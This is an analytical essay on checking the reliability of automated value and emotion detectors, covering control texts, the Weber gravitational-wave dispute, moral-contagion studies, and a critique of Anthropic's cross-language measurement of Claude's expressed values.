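If both versions of a text deserve the same label, any average change in the labels comes from the detector. Counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0:

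detector's contribution = average over all pairs of (label of version A − label of version B)

Suppose 400 pairs lack the value. The detector flags 4 of them in both versions, 28 only in version A and 8 only in version B. The average change is (28 − 8) ÷ 400 = 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. In 400 other pairs, which express the value, the detector flags 60% of the A versions and 50% of the B versions, a change of 10 points.

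These two averages are the gaps in the false positive rate (5 points) and the true positive rate (10 points). The formula for group differences multiplies the first by the share of texts without the value and the second by the share with it. If the value appears in 5% of the real texts, the detector contributes 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25 points. Subtracting this from a measured difference of 7 points leaves 1.75. Dividing by the average true positive rate minus the average false positive rate (0.55 − 0.055) corrects for the usual shrinkage and gives a true difference of about 3.5 points. An analyst who simply averaged all 800 pairs would get a contribution of 7.5 points and wrongly conclude that the detector had produced the whole finding.

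The subtraction accounts only for the edited feature. If the two groups also write about different topics, the detector may make different mistakes on those topics. Pairs of texts can't show this difference, because a text's topic can't be changed while keeping everything else the same.

### The experimenters' regress

A critic can always ask whether the control itself is any good. The sociologist Harry Collins made this problem famous with a case from physics. In 1969, Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which general relativity predicts. His detector, a large aluminum bar with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal, recorded about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmologists could explain. Six other experiments found nothing.

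The six failures count against Weber only if the other detectors worked. But physicists judge a detector by whether it gives right results, and they need a good detector to know which results are right. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. According to Collins (quoted in Feiten, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*), physicists judged each other's work partly by the experimenter's reputation, university and even nationality, because no scientific test could settle the matter. Feiten points out that scientists may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available, so their use doesn't show that scientific tests had run out.

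The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that detectors can be calibrated on a *surrogate signal*, an artificial signal of known strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, gives his side of the dispute. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the output. Weber could not find such pulses in his own detector's output, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Weber suggested that real waves came in longer pulses, which suited his method better, so the critics applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber also reported simultaneous peaks in two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. Such recordings can't contain simultaneous events, so the comparison was an accidental test with a known answer.

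Collins answered that a surrogate is useful only if it affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real signal. One physicist objected at the time that a pulse at one end of a bar is unlike a wave that acts on the whole bar. Franklin partly concedes this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, where he calls the case atypical because the surrogate's adequacy is clear in most experiments. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground and describes the dispute as both social and evidential.

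Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's. The calibration, the reanalysis and the four-hour error are independent evidence, so a defender of Weber would have had to explain away each one separately. But Collins's condition is fair, and it matters more for texts. Physicists had a theory of how a pulse shakes a metal bar, but nobody has an equally good theory of how a language model's response to an invented post differs from its response to a real one.

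### How far reading helps

People can read a post for themselves, but they can't sense a gravitational wave directly. Collins accepted that the circle is easy to break when people agree on what counts as success. He gave the example of a type of laser that was hard to get working, but whose builders always knew when it did because a working one could vaporize concrete. The correct result for a reboot notice is just as clear.

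Many value judgments aren't like that. Epstein and colleagues made their raters pass a short test before rating any posts, and someone had to decide the right answers to that test. A critic can ask how anyone knows that the test picks good readers, which is Collins's question applied to the test itself.

How much readers' verdicts need checking depends on how the study defines the value. If it defines a value's prevalence as the share of texts in which most readers from some population see it, those readers' verdicts are what is being measured, and they need no further check once the population is fixed. If it uses Schwartz's definitions, readers can misapply them, so controls should mostly be texts on which trained readers agree. This leaves the borderline texts untested.

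### Can the letters X, Y and Z spread a tweet?

A control can also be an absurd measurement instead of an invented text. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) used a word list to count moral-emotional words, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word went with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called *moral contagion*.

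Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result on the original data and then applied the method to 380,471 tweets from six other collections. They also ran the analysis with a deliberately silly predictor, the number of X's, Y's and Z's in each tweet. The table shows the change in a tweet's spread for each additional word or letter:

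| Collection | Moral-emotional word | Letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | Not significant | +1% |
| Brexit result | Not significant | Not significant |
| Women's March | Not significant | −11% |

A higher letter count appeared to increase the spread of tweets in four of the six collections, while a higher count of moral-emotional words appeared to do so in only two. The letter count also predicted spread better than the count of moral-emotional words alone in five collections. The full moral model, which also counts purely moral and purely emotional words, predicted spread better than the letter count in four.

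A program that counts letters makes no labeling mistakes, so detector error can't explain the result for X, Y and Z. This control tests the rest of the study, including the choice of tweets and the regression, and here it revealed a fault. The most likely cause is tweet length. Longer tweets contain more of every letter and more words of every kind, so if they spread further for any reason, letter counts and word counts will both appear to increase sharing. Burton and colleagues reran the analysis on the three largest collections with many combinations of control variables, and the median effect of the letters stayed positive. But only some of those combinations included length, so the median can't rule out this explanation.

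Solovev and Pröllochs (2022), in *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, applied the same test to their own finding. In 691,234 tweets by politicians, journalists and activists, the odds that a reply was hateful rose by 9% to 21% with each additional moral-emotional word. The letters had effects close to zero. The main regressions controlled for word count and for differences between authors, so this result fits the idea that length was the problem in the earlier case. However, they predicted hateful replies instead of retweets.

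Brady and Van Bavel, two of the original researchers, responded to the doubts about moral contagion in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). In a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, they and their colleagues found a 15% increase per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 19%. They also found the effect when they used GPT-3.5 instead of the word list to label the messages.

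This is a good answer to the charge that the effect fails to appear in new data. The pooled average is positive, even if the effect varies between topics, as *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* also found on Chinese social media. It is a weaker answer to the objection raised by the letters. A confounder such as length would be present in every new sample, and it could also bias an analysis of GPT-3.5's labels, since a longer message has more room for moral emotion. A better test would run the same regression with hundreds of random word lists that occur as often as the moral-emotional words, and check whether the real list stands out. As with Bollen and colleagues' random phrases, the lists would have to match the real one on the suspected confounder.

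Burton and colleagues also compared the word list with human judgments of whether tweets were moral. Given a random moral tweet and a random non-moral one, a score based on the list ranked the moral tweet higher 83% of the time in tweets about #MeToo, but only 52% of the time in a collection of hate speech. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The list worked well on #MeToo tweets, so poor detection is unlikely to explain the negative result there.

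But that result also changes with the detector. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) relabeled all nine collections from both sides of the dispute with a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano. The association with retweets was positive and significant in seven, and for #MeToo it went from −9% to +92%. The estimate changed this much even though the model was only slightly more accurate than two word lists on tweets with human labels (72% versus 68% to 70%). Part of the change must come from the construct, since Cheng and colleagues asked the model about basic moral concerns rather than moral-emotional words. They did not run the letter test on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the larger effect reflects morality.

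### A thousand Russian texts

The largest recent test set for values with one intended answer per text comes from *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of ten values in an older version of Schwartz's scheme. The researchers used ValueLlama, a language model trained to detect values, to label 70,649 existing texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics. GPT-4.1-mini also labeled 43,165 of these, and the two models chose the same value for 14,516. From these, the researchers selected the 100 texts with the highest scores for each value, limiting how many could come from one source.

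Two people then read each text and picked one of the ten values, without knowing the models' choice. At least one reader chose the same value as the models for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. Only one reader agreed with the models on 339 texts, and neither did on 50. Many of the 339 probably express two values, but each reader could pick only one.

Twenty language models, given the names of the ten values but no definitions, matched the intended answer 68% of the time on average. On the 611 texts where both readers supported the answer, they matched it 71% of the time, so a faulty answer key explains few of their mistakes. The most frequent confusions mostly went in one direction:

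| Intended value | Models' answer | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models tended to read concern for everyone (universalism) as kindness to particular people (benevolence), and rule-following as a wish for safety. Such confusions can create false differences between groups. Suppose 10% of the texts in each of two groups express benevolence, but 20% of group A's texts express universalism and only 10% of group B's do. If a detector labels 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, it adds 5.9 points to A's measured benevolence rate and 2.95 to B's. Group A then appears about 3 points more benevolent than group B.

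Models differ greatly in how often they confuse particular values. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism, so the two models could easily report opposite differences between the same groups.

Some of these errors might disappear with a better prompt. The human readers had a guide with definitions and examples, and it's hard to guess Schwartz's meaning of "universalism" from the everyday one. Every text in the set has a value, and "none" isn't an available answer, so the set can't measure how often a detector finds values in neutral texts.

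One comparison suggests that the answer key favors language models. Gemma-4-26B, the model that matched the key most often, did so 86% of the time, compared with 78% for individual human readers. Two other language models had chosen both the texts and the answers, so Gemma may match the key more often because it tends to judge texts the way they do. It may also simply be more accurate than the human readers.

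### Planted errors and an incomplete answer key

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted false claims to test judges that check answers against source passages. For each of 300 questions, they had a language model change one fact wherever it appeared in the supporting passages. In passages about the basketball player Caitlin Clark's first season, for example, the model changed a 48% rise in league attendance to 35%. Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three then judged every answer against the original passages without being told what had changed.

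The researchers kept an edit for the main analysis only if it passed five checks. The new fact had to be the same type as the original, contradict it, change the answer and appear consistently in all the altered passages, and no trace of the original could remain. Of the 300 edits, 275 passed.

When an answer repeated the planted claim, the judges caught it 85% of the time. They also flagged answers that avoided the claim in 209 of 1,087 verdicts (19%). A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly a false alarm. Of the 25, 22 were other real errors, 2 came from mistakes in the answer key and 1 was unclear. In one of the real errors, the answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but credited the SEC with an accounting rule that the source attributed to another body.

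The answer key recorded only whether an answer contained the planted claim, while the judges looked for any error. The edits to the passages may have caused some of the other errors. Most of the apparent false alarms (176 of 209) concerned answers that refused, called the evidence insufficient or reported that the passages conflicted. Such answers may have described the altered passages fairly, but the judges had only the originals, for which those descriptions could be false.

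If the 25 cases had been a random sample, at most about 12% of the apparent false alarms could be genuine, or about 2% of the verdicts instead of 19%. But Selvam and Ghosh picked the cases to cover different kinds of answer, and only one person reviewed them. The result shows convincingly that 19% is too high, but it is weak evidence for any particular lower figure.

A researcher who adds an appeal to security to a real post about a neighborhood watch knows that the post now expresses security, but it may already have expressed benevolence. An answer key that lists only security would then count a correct detection of benevolence as an error. The researcher should either score only the planted value or have people check the finished text for all the others.

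### When test texts mislead

Constructed texts may be easier than natural ones. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favors clear examples, since they discarded every text on which the two labeling models disagreed, about two-thirds of the texts both had labeled. On an easy test, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose a sound detector passes 95% of the time and a faulty one passes 60% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a sound detector as from a faulty one (95 ÷ 60), but a failure is 8 times as likely from a faulty detector as from a sound one (40 ÷ 5).

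Passing a harder test is stronger evidence that a detector is sound. If a faulty detector passed only 10% of the time, a sound one would be 9.5 times as likely to pass. The simplest way to make a test harder is to start from real texts and change as little as possible, which keeps their typos, irony and digressions. The researcher can also mix the controls with natural texts and ask readers to pick out the artificial ones. If readers can tell them apart, the detector may be able to as well.

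Texts written by a language model raise a further problem, because they may contain the same clichés that the detector relies on. A model asked for an appeal to tradition might write about "timeless customs passed down through generations", which a related model will easily detect. A detector can then score 98% on the planted texts and still miss the appeal to tradition when a person writes, "We did it Dad's way again." In Collins's terms, such texts are a surrogate that resembles what the detector picks up more than it resembles the signal itself.

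Using a different model to write the texts helps less than one might expect, because models from different developers often make the same errors. Telling the writer to avoid the value's name and its usual synonyms helps more, and having people write the texts is better still. A quick check is to search all the texts for a dozen stock phrases. If the search finds nearly all the planted texts but few of the natural texts in which readers see the value, the planted texts are too formulaic.

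The main danger with matched pairs is that the edit also changes the value expressed in the text. A translator working into a language with formal and informal words for "you" has to choose one, and the formal word may add respect for elders that the original lacked. Changing the author's name on the post "I fast because my family always has" may make the fast read as a religious custom instead of a diet. In such cases the label should change, but the arithmetic above would count the change as a detector error.

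Readers can measure how much the values expressed in a text differ between its two versions. One set of people labels the first version of each text and a comparable set labels the second, so that nobody compares the two. If the detector's labels change by 5 points on average and the readers' by 2, the best estimate of the detector's own contribution is 3 points. That estimate has a wider margin of error than either change alone because both changes are uncertain.

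But if the readers share the detector's bias, the subtraction removes the error the pairs were meant to reveal. So for pairs in two dialects, the readers should be fluent in both.

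## Measuring the values Claude expresses

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude expresses more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigor in English and Russian. The finding is based on hundreds of thousands of real conversations. The detector that labeled them was also a Claude model, using a method from a study Anthropic had published a year earlier.

### What reviewers checked in 2025

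*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. It defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values in its own words, about four per conversation. This produced 3,307 different values, of which the most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%).

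Under this definition, even a trivial exchange expresses several values. In one example from the appendix, Claude shortens listing titles for party decorations and a fake pudding. The detector found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. It found no values when run with a stricter prompt limited to those Claude had stated outright.

Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the extracted values 98.8% of the time. Six reviewers read 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, along with the detector's list of values and its written reasoning. They were told to think of the values they would have named themselves, check that the list covered these, and check that the reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. Because they could see the detector's answer while looking for missed values, they were more likely to approve it.

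The 98.8% approval rate has a published margin of 3.3 points, which is consistent with 79 approvals in 80 verdicts and an interval from 93% to 99.8%. Each verdict covered a whole list of values, so a reviewer could approve a list with three good values and one doubtful one. The 98.8% is therefore not the precision of individual labels. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

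The check shows that the detector's lists usually look reasonable to a reader. It offers little support for comparing languages, because the validation results aren't broken down by language. Conversations that people choose to submit as feedback may also differ from ordinary ones.

### Differences between models and languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones and sampled 309,815 conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation, producing about 105 million labels.

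The researchers next looked for values that tend to occur together and combined them into four axes. A conversation's position on the warmth–rigor axis, for example, depends on whether it has more labels such as "encouragement" or more labels such as "accuracy". The table gives the models' average positions in standard deviations from the overall average:

| Axis | Models at the two ends | Languages at the two ends |
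|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Sonnet 4.6 (0.14 toward deference), Opus 4.7 (0.24 toward caution) | Arabic, English |
| Warmth–rigor | Sonnet 4.6 (0.17 toward warmth), Opus 4.6 (0.10 toward rigor) | Hindi and Arabic, English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Opus 4.7 (0.23 toward depth), Sonnet 4.6 (0.14 toward brevity) | English, Arabic |
| Candor–execution | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 | Dutch, Indonesian |

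For the languages, Anthropic's text gives an order but no numbers. It does say that languages differ most in warmth–rigor and candor–execution.

The differences between models are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation scores as warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time. The choice of model accounts for roughly 1.5% of the variation along the warmth–rigor axis. Together, the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in the labels that remains after statistical controls, so two conversations with the same four scores can still express quite different values.

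Chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so a gap of 0.02 standard deviations between two languages would be statistically significant. But a systematic error that small would also produce a significant gap.

Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. Without these controls, Claude might seem warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for more personal advice. But the controls depend on accurate labels, and the tool that labeled Claude's values also produced these labels from the same conversations. If it mislabels the values Hindi speakers express, the adjustment will be wrong too.

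The controls also leave out some differences between users. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.6 as mirroring the user's tone and formality. If people write to it more politely in Hindi than in Russian, its replies may be warmer in Hindi even though it treats the two languages alike. The warmth would be real, but it would come from how users write. Anthropic also doesn't list reply length among the controls, and longer replies have more room for corrections and caveats.

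### How the detector could produce the pattern

The main rival explanation is that the detector scores the same conduct differently in different languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the detector was Sonnet 4.6. It might count courtesies that are standard in Hindi replies as warmth, or miss a correction in Hindi because Claude phrased it politely. Since the axis sets warmth against rigor, either error would make Hindi conversations look warmer.

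Anthropic's description of the pattern fits both explanations. Anthropic describes the warmth in Hindi and Arabic as polite language, humor, playfulness and praise for people's ideas and work. Politeness may partly come from grammar, but it is harder to see how grammar could create a joke or a compliment. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence, and a reader could count each of these. But the descriptions summarize notes that the detector wrote while assigning the labels, so they can't confirm that the labels are right.

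A small detector error could make conversations in one language look warmer. Suppose the warm end of an axis consisted of ten equally weighted labels, each present in 20% of conversations, with an average correlation of 0.1 between them. If the detector assigned each label 3.5 points more often in Hindi, the average Hindi conversation would score 0.2 standard deviations warmer. A false positive rate 4.4 points higher in Hindi would be enough to produce this shift.

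Anthropic could look for such a tendency without reading any conversations by counting the labels of every kind in each language. English and Arabic lean in opposite directions on all four axes. That contrast may be real, or one general difference, such as reply length, may be affecting many labels at once.

### The manual review and the translated conversations

The Decoder reports that Anthropic validated the method with a manual review and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, and that the company does not rule out remaining language-dependent bias. The article gives no results for either check, so readers cannot tell from it how large any remaining bias could be.

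The translation test would be more precise if every conversation existed in all eight languages. With 800 such conversations, and a correlation of 0.8 between the detector's scores for two versions of a conversation, the test would measure the shift between two languages to within about 0.04 standard deviations. If each conversation were in only one language, there would be about 100 per language, and the margin of error would be about 0.12, which is as large as some of the differences between models.

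Translation can also change what the test measures. *Translationese* is language that carries traces of the text it was translated from. *Multilingual & Cultural Annotation* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, calls it a hidden artifact and warns that translated benchmarks test translationese instead of a model's grasp of the native language. An English reply translated into Hindi may lack the courtesies that Claude uses when it writes in Hindi. If the detector mistakes those courtesies for warmth, a test on translated text won't reveal the error, and the detector will look more reliable than it is.

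Translation can also add warmth. If the translator used a respectful form of address, for example, the detector may be right to report more warmth. A language model used as the translator might add the same warmth that Claude shows when it writes in Hindi. So bilingual readers need to compare the tone of the two versions before researchers can interpret the score, whether or not it changed.

### What the models' reputations can confirm

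Anthropic also argues that its method is "tracking something real" because the axes match what people already thought of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff had described Opus 4.6 as brief, and the company's launch post had called Sonnet 4.6 "warm, honest, and prosocial". The Decoder objects that the profiles mostly match Anthropic's own descriptions, so the match is not an independent check.

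The objection is largely right but slightly overstated. Users who complain about hedging have read the replies without seeing the detector's labels, so their impressions are some evidence, though not very strong. If the detector had ranked the three models on warmth at random, Sonnet 4.6 would have come first one time in three. A correct match therefore multiplies the odds that the ranking is sound by at most three, and by less if the researchers could choose which impressions to compare with which axes.

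Some of the matches are also weaker than they sound. Honesty is one of the main values at the candor end of its axis, yet the summary of Sonnet 4.6's profile lists leanings toward deference, warmth and brevity, but not candor. Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 the most rigorous of the three models, but its own figures point to Opus 4.6. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their positions on an axis should add up to about zero, as they do for caution and depth. If Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10 toward rigor, Opus 4.7 should be at only about 0.07 toward rigor.

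Even with a perfect match, the detector could be sound for comparing models but badly biased for comparing languages, because the sample has the same mix of languages for every model. If the detector scores all Hindi replies 0.2 standard deviations too warm, the error raises all three models' averages by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

The same balance also protects the language comparison from bias in the judge. Sonnet 4.6 labeled its own conversations along with those of the two Opus models, and judges sometimes favor models from their own developer. According to AI News, Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk in 2025, that using Claude to categorize values might bias the results toward its own principles. If Sonnet 4.6 overstates the warmth of its own replies, it distorts the comparison of models, but the differences between languages stay the same as long as it does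 so equally in every language.

Anthropic could run a further check on data it already has by comparing Hindi with English separately for each model. If the gap were 0.4 standard deviations for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1 for Opus 4.7, a uniform misreading of Hindi could explain at most 0.1 standard deviations of Sonnet's gap. Equal gaps would be harder to interpret, because they could come from the detector or from training data that the three models share.

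### Tests with translated questions

Researchers can avoid the labeling problem by asking a model questions with fixed answer choices, because the chosen answer is the data. The magazine The Argument asked several AI models survey questions in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish, and found that their answers were mostly consistent across languages. In all six languages, for example, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. With some exceptions, they gave secular and liberal answers even in languages whose typical speakers hold other views.

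Finer scales reveal more variation. When a user asks them to rate sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society", two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) give different scores in different languages. Arabic prompts shifted the scores in broadly similar directions in all four models. No detector interpreted these answers, so labeling errors can't explain the shifts. But a translated question can have a different force from the original, which would affect both developers' models alike.

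The two results are compatible because language can change how strongly a model takes a position without changing which side it takes. For example, a model that scores a topic 90 in English and 75 in Arabic would probably choose "agree" in both languages if the question offered only a few options.

Neither test measures warmth, which depends more on how Claude delivers an answer than on the position it takes. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) comes closer. It tested Claude Sonnet on 55 items from the World Values Survey, both as direct questions and as realistic requests for advice. When the prompt stated a cultural context, Claude changed its framing but not its positions. A stated culture is not the same as a language, but the result shows how The Argument and Anthropic could both be right, since Claude could hold the same views in Hindi and Russian and still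 express them more warmly in Hindi.

Other tests fill only part of the gap. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the evidence behind earlier tests. One of these ran a 57-item version of Schwartz's survey on 30 models, but used Chinese as well as English for only six of them. In another, 19 models described 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official UN languages, which include Arabic, English and Russian but not Hindi. That test had no human baseline.

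### Outside analysts and the same detector

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and analyzed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could object to their findings only on grounds such as privacy, confidentiality and accuracy, and the groups may publish results inconvenient for the company.

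The groups do their analysis independently, but they use Claude as the detector. They write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and they see only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers are sensitive to a question's wording and that errors are hard to catch, because no one can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude. If Claude mistakes courtesy in Hindi for affection, an outside team that asks it about warmth will get the same error in its results.

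In an early result from Oxford, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Warm replies may cheer people up, cheerful people may draw out warm replies, or Claude may judge both sides of a friendly-sounding conversation too generously. If warm replies do make people more positive, then some of what users express results from Claude's warmth, and Anthropic's control for the user's values could hide part of a real difference between languages.

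METR came closer to an independent check. It used Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. Warmth can't be timed, so a similar check for it would need labels from people.

Anthropic could also give the same conversations to a model from another developer. *Value Faces* (2026) had 12 models rate how strongly people in 245 conversations expressed ten of Schwartz's values, on a scale from 1 to 5. On single ratings, two models differed by 0.84 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random ratings. When the researchers averaged the ratings into profiles, the models largely agreed on the order of the values, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

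Another model would therefore probably produce a similar overall profile of Claude. But a gap between languages could be much smaller than the differences that determine how ten values rank, and models that misread Hindi in the same way would agree on the wrong gap. Replacing the detector is still worthwhile because it tests whether the pattern depends on a Claude model reading Claude's replies. Anthropic could run an open-weight model on its own servers to keep the conversations within the company.

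### A test that separates Claude from the detector

In ordinary conversations, the language in which Claude writes a reply is always the language in which the detector reads it. A test has to separate the two. Suppose that Hindi conversations score 0.3 standard deviations warmer than English ones. Translating replies in both directions gives four combinations, and the two explanations predict different scores for two of them:

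| Claude writes in | Detector reads in | Score if Claude is warmer in Hindi | Score if the detector reads Hindi as warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0 | 0 |
| English | Hindi | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hindi | English | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Anthropic's main analysis covers only the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same scores.

Researchers could fill in the table without using private conversations. They would collect about 400 requests, such as business plans that need feedback, from people who agree to share them, and professional translators would prepare each one in English and Hindi. Claude would answer both versions. Other translators would translate each reply into the other language, and Sonnet 4.6 would label all four versions separately, using the prompt from the original study. If scores for the two original replies to the same request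 correlate at 0.5, the average difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations.

People fluent in both languages would then check what the translators had changed. Different readers would get the originals and the translations. They should mark passages that praise the user's work, correct a detail or ask for evidence, and mark routine courtesies separately. They should not be asked for an overall impression of warmth, because they can see the language and may expect Hindi to sound warmer. With 400 replies in each language, they could measure to within about 7 percentage points any difference in the share of replies that contain a correction.

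These counts would also show what the finding means. If Hindi replies contain more courtesies but just as much praise and as many corrections, Claude is more polite in Hindi, and "less rigorous" is the wrong description. If they contain fewer corrections of the same business plans, Hindi speakers are getting less criticism, however the detector scores the tone.

The matched requests would have the same content and tone in both languages, unlike those in ordinary conversations. If the gap in warmth fell from 0.3 to 0.1 when Claude answered matched requests, and neither the detector nor the translators had affected the gap, most of the original gap would come from differences in what people ask and how they write.
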